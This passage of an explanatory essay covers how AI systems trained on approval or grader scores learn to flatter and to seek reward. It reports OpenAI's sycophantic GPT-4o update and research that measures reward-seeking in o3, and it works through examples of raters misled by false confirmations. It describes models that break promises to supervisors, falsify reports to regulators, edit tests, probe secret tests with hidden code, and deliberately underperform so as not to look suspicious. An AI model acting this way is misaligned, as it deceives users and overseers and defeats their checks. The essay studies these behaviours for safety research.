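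The study is relevant to Arthur mainly because it shows the risk of Hugh seeing too little. A reward model without access to the story is a model of a badly informed overseer. An approval learner that used it would choose the same persuasive wrong arguments, even with no incentive to change anyone's mind.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on feedback from users and had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

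The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't publish a test of the ratings reward alone, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. In an initial statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

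OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The results of its automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead because of their reaction. It finished the release on a Friday and began to restore the old version the following Monday.

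Users' approval was thus part of both the model's training and the decision whether to release it, so checking approval before release was unlikely to reveal errors caused by training on it. As with the twenty copies of Arthur, choosing between versions by their ratings can favour a manipulative one even if every version is an approval learner.

### Rating the outcome and allowing for false beliefs

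A user who rates a flight booking only after she reaches the airport won't reward the chatbot for lying about it. Waiting until then is slow, so a developer could have another model simulate what would happen and show her the result before she rates the booking.

Suppose the office user immediately gives 0.9 to a false confirmation and 0.3 to an honest report of the error. If she sees the consequences before rating, she gives the lie 0 and the honest report 0.6, because the report left her time to book another flight. But the simulator might also treat the confirmation as true and show her a pleasant trip, in which case she still gives the lie 0.9. If this happens with probability q, the lie gets 0.9q on average, which is higher than the honest report's rating when q is above 67%. The simulator therefore needs the booking tool's error message as input.

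The rating also has to account for consequences far enough in the future. Williams and colleagues' advice setting already delayed the rating until simulated users had acted, and this taught the chatbot to encourage harmful choices, because the users had enjoyed the first cigarette but hadn't yet suffered from the habit.

The result also depends on who gives the rating. If the simulation runs past HACK and the simulated, hacked Hugh gives the rating, HACK gets 1.0 again. The present Hugh can still object if he reads a description of what would happen to him. Simulating consequences can correct a person's mistakes about the world, but it protects against a change in her standards only if she gives the rating before the change. *MONA*'s loan experiment also showed that approval based on a predicted outcome can reward an exploit that the overseer doesn't notice.

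A developer could instead leave the rating as it is and correct for what the rater wrongly believed. Suppose the user gives 0.9 if she thinks she has a ticket and 0.1 if she thinks she hasn't, and a confirmation convinces her 95% of the time. False confirmations then get an average of

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

A learner that treats the user as having seen the error message will infer that she likes false confirmations. If it accounts for the fact that she couldn't see the message and for how much she trusts the chatbot, it can infer that she based her rating on the belief that she had a ticket.

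This correction works only if the learner is right about what she believes. If it assumes a confirmation convinces her only half the time, the same 0.86 fits a user who gives 0.9 with a ticket and 0.82 without one, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.82 is also 0.86. It would then infer that she hardly cares whether she can fly. Cases in which she later found out the truth would help separate these explanations, but they would not include the worst lies, which she never discovers.

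Giving the judge the missing facts is simpler, where possible. Chandna and colleagues did this for the reward model in their main repair, but they also gave the language model the missing text, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of a better-informed judge.

### When the grader and the developer want different things

Much of today's training relies on automatic graders, such as programs that run tests on a model's code. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power overall than the initial training on web text, with models trained in about a million environments. A model trained this way can learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

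In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by changing the model's belief and observing whether its behaviour changed to match.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work well, because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the users' as a test, and submitted the code that users were supposed to want. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and style guides, that described what different parties preferred. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

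Early attempts that described only one party failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. So Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

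logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double),

where logit R is the logarithm of R / (1 − R). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly all cases, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further towards the grader, so the training had still moved it towards users.

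They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed their preferences.

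| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

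All the o3 results come from one training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the trend was weak or uncertain. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the method also gave the expected result for two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These models had been rewarded for code that passed tests, and had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

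In this experiment, a reward-seeking model is more like Arthur than AIXI, because it predicts what a judge would reward and does that. The late version of o3 deceived its supervisor but didn't try to change the grader's judgement, so the result isn't evidence that predicting approval leads to manipulating the ratings. It is relevant to what a learner takes a rating to mean. The leadership's wishes correspond roughly to the office user's considered judgement, and the grader's score to the number in the file. As training went on, the grader's score had more and more influence over what the model did.

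### Why training might spread this habit

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

The habit of working out what the grader checks could become more common than any trick that works on only one kind of task, even if the habit starts out much rarer. Suppose a model practises 10,000 times, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. Such a trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, while the habit can be rewarded up to 10,000 times because it applies to every kind.

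*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency. More varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking thoughts. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in that probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

These explanations concern how training shapes a policy, whereas Arthur's rule for choosing actions is fixed in advance. But a trained network would have to make Arthur's predictions, and the same pressure could favour a network that predicts what ends up in the file, since that works for every kind of rating.

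Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of reward-seeking in models from 2026. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to fit. Even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

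In most of these cases the model tried to find out or guess what would score well, which Arthur is supposed to do. An incident in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos comes closer to manipulation, because a model gave up part of its score to influence what a person would conclude. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
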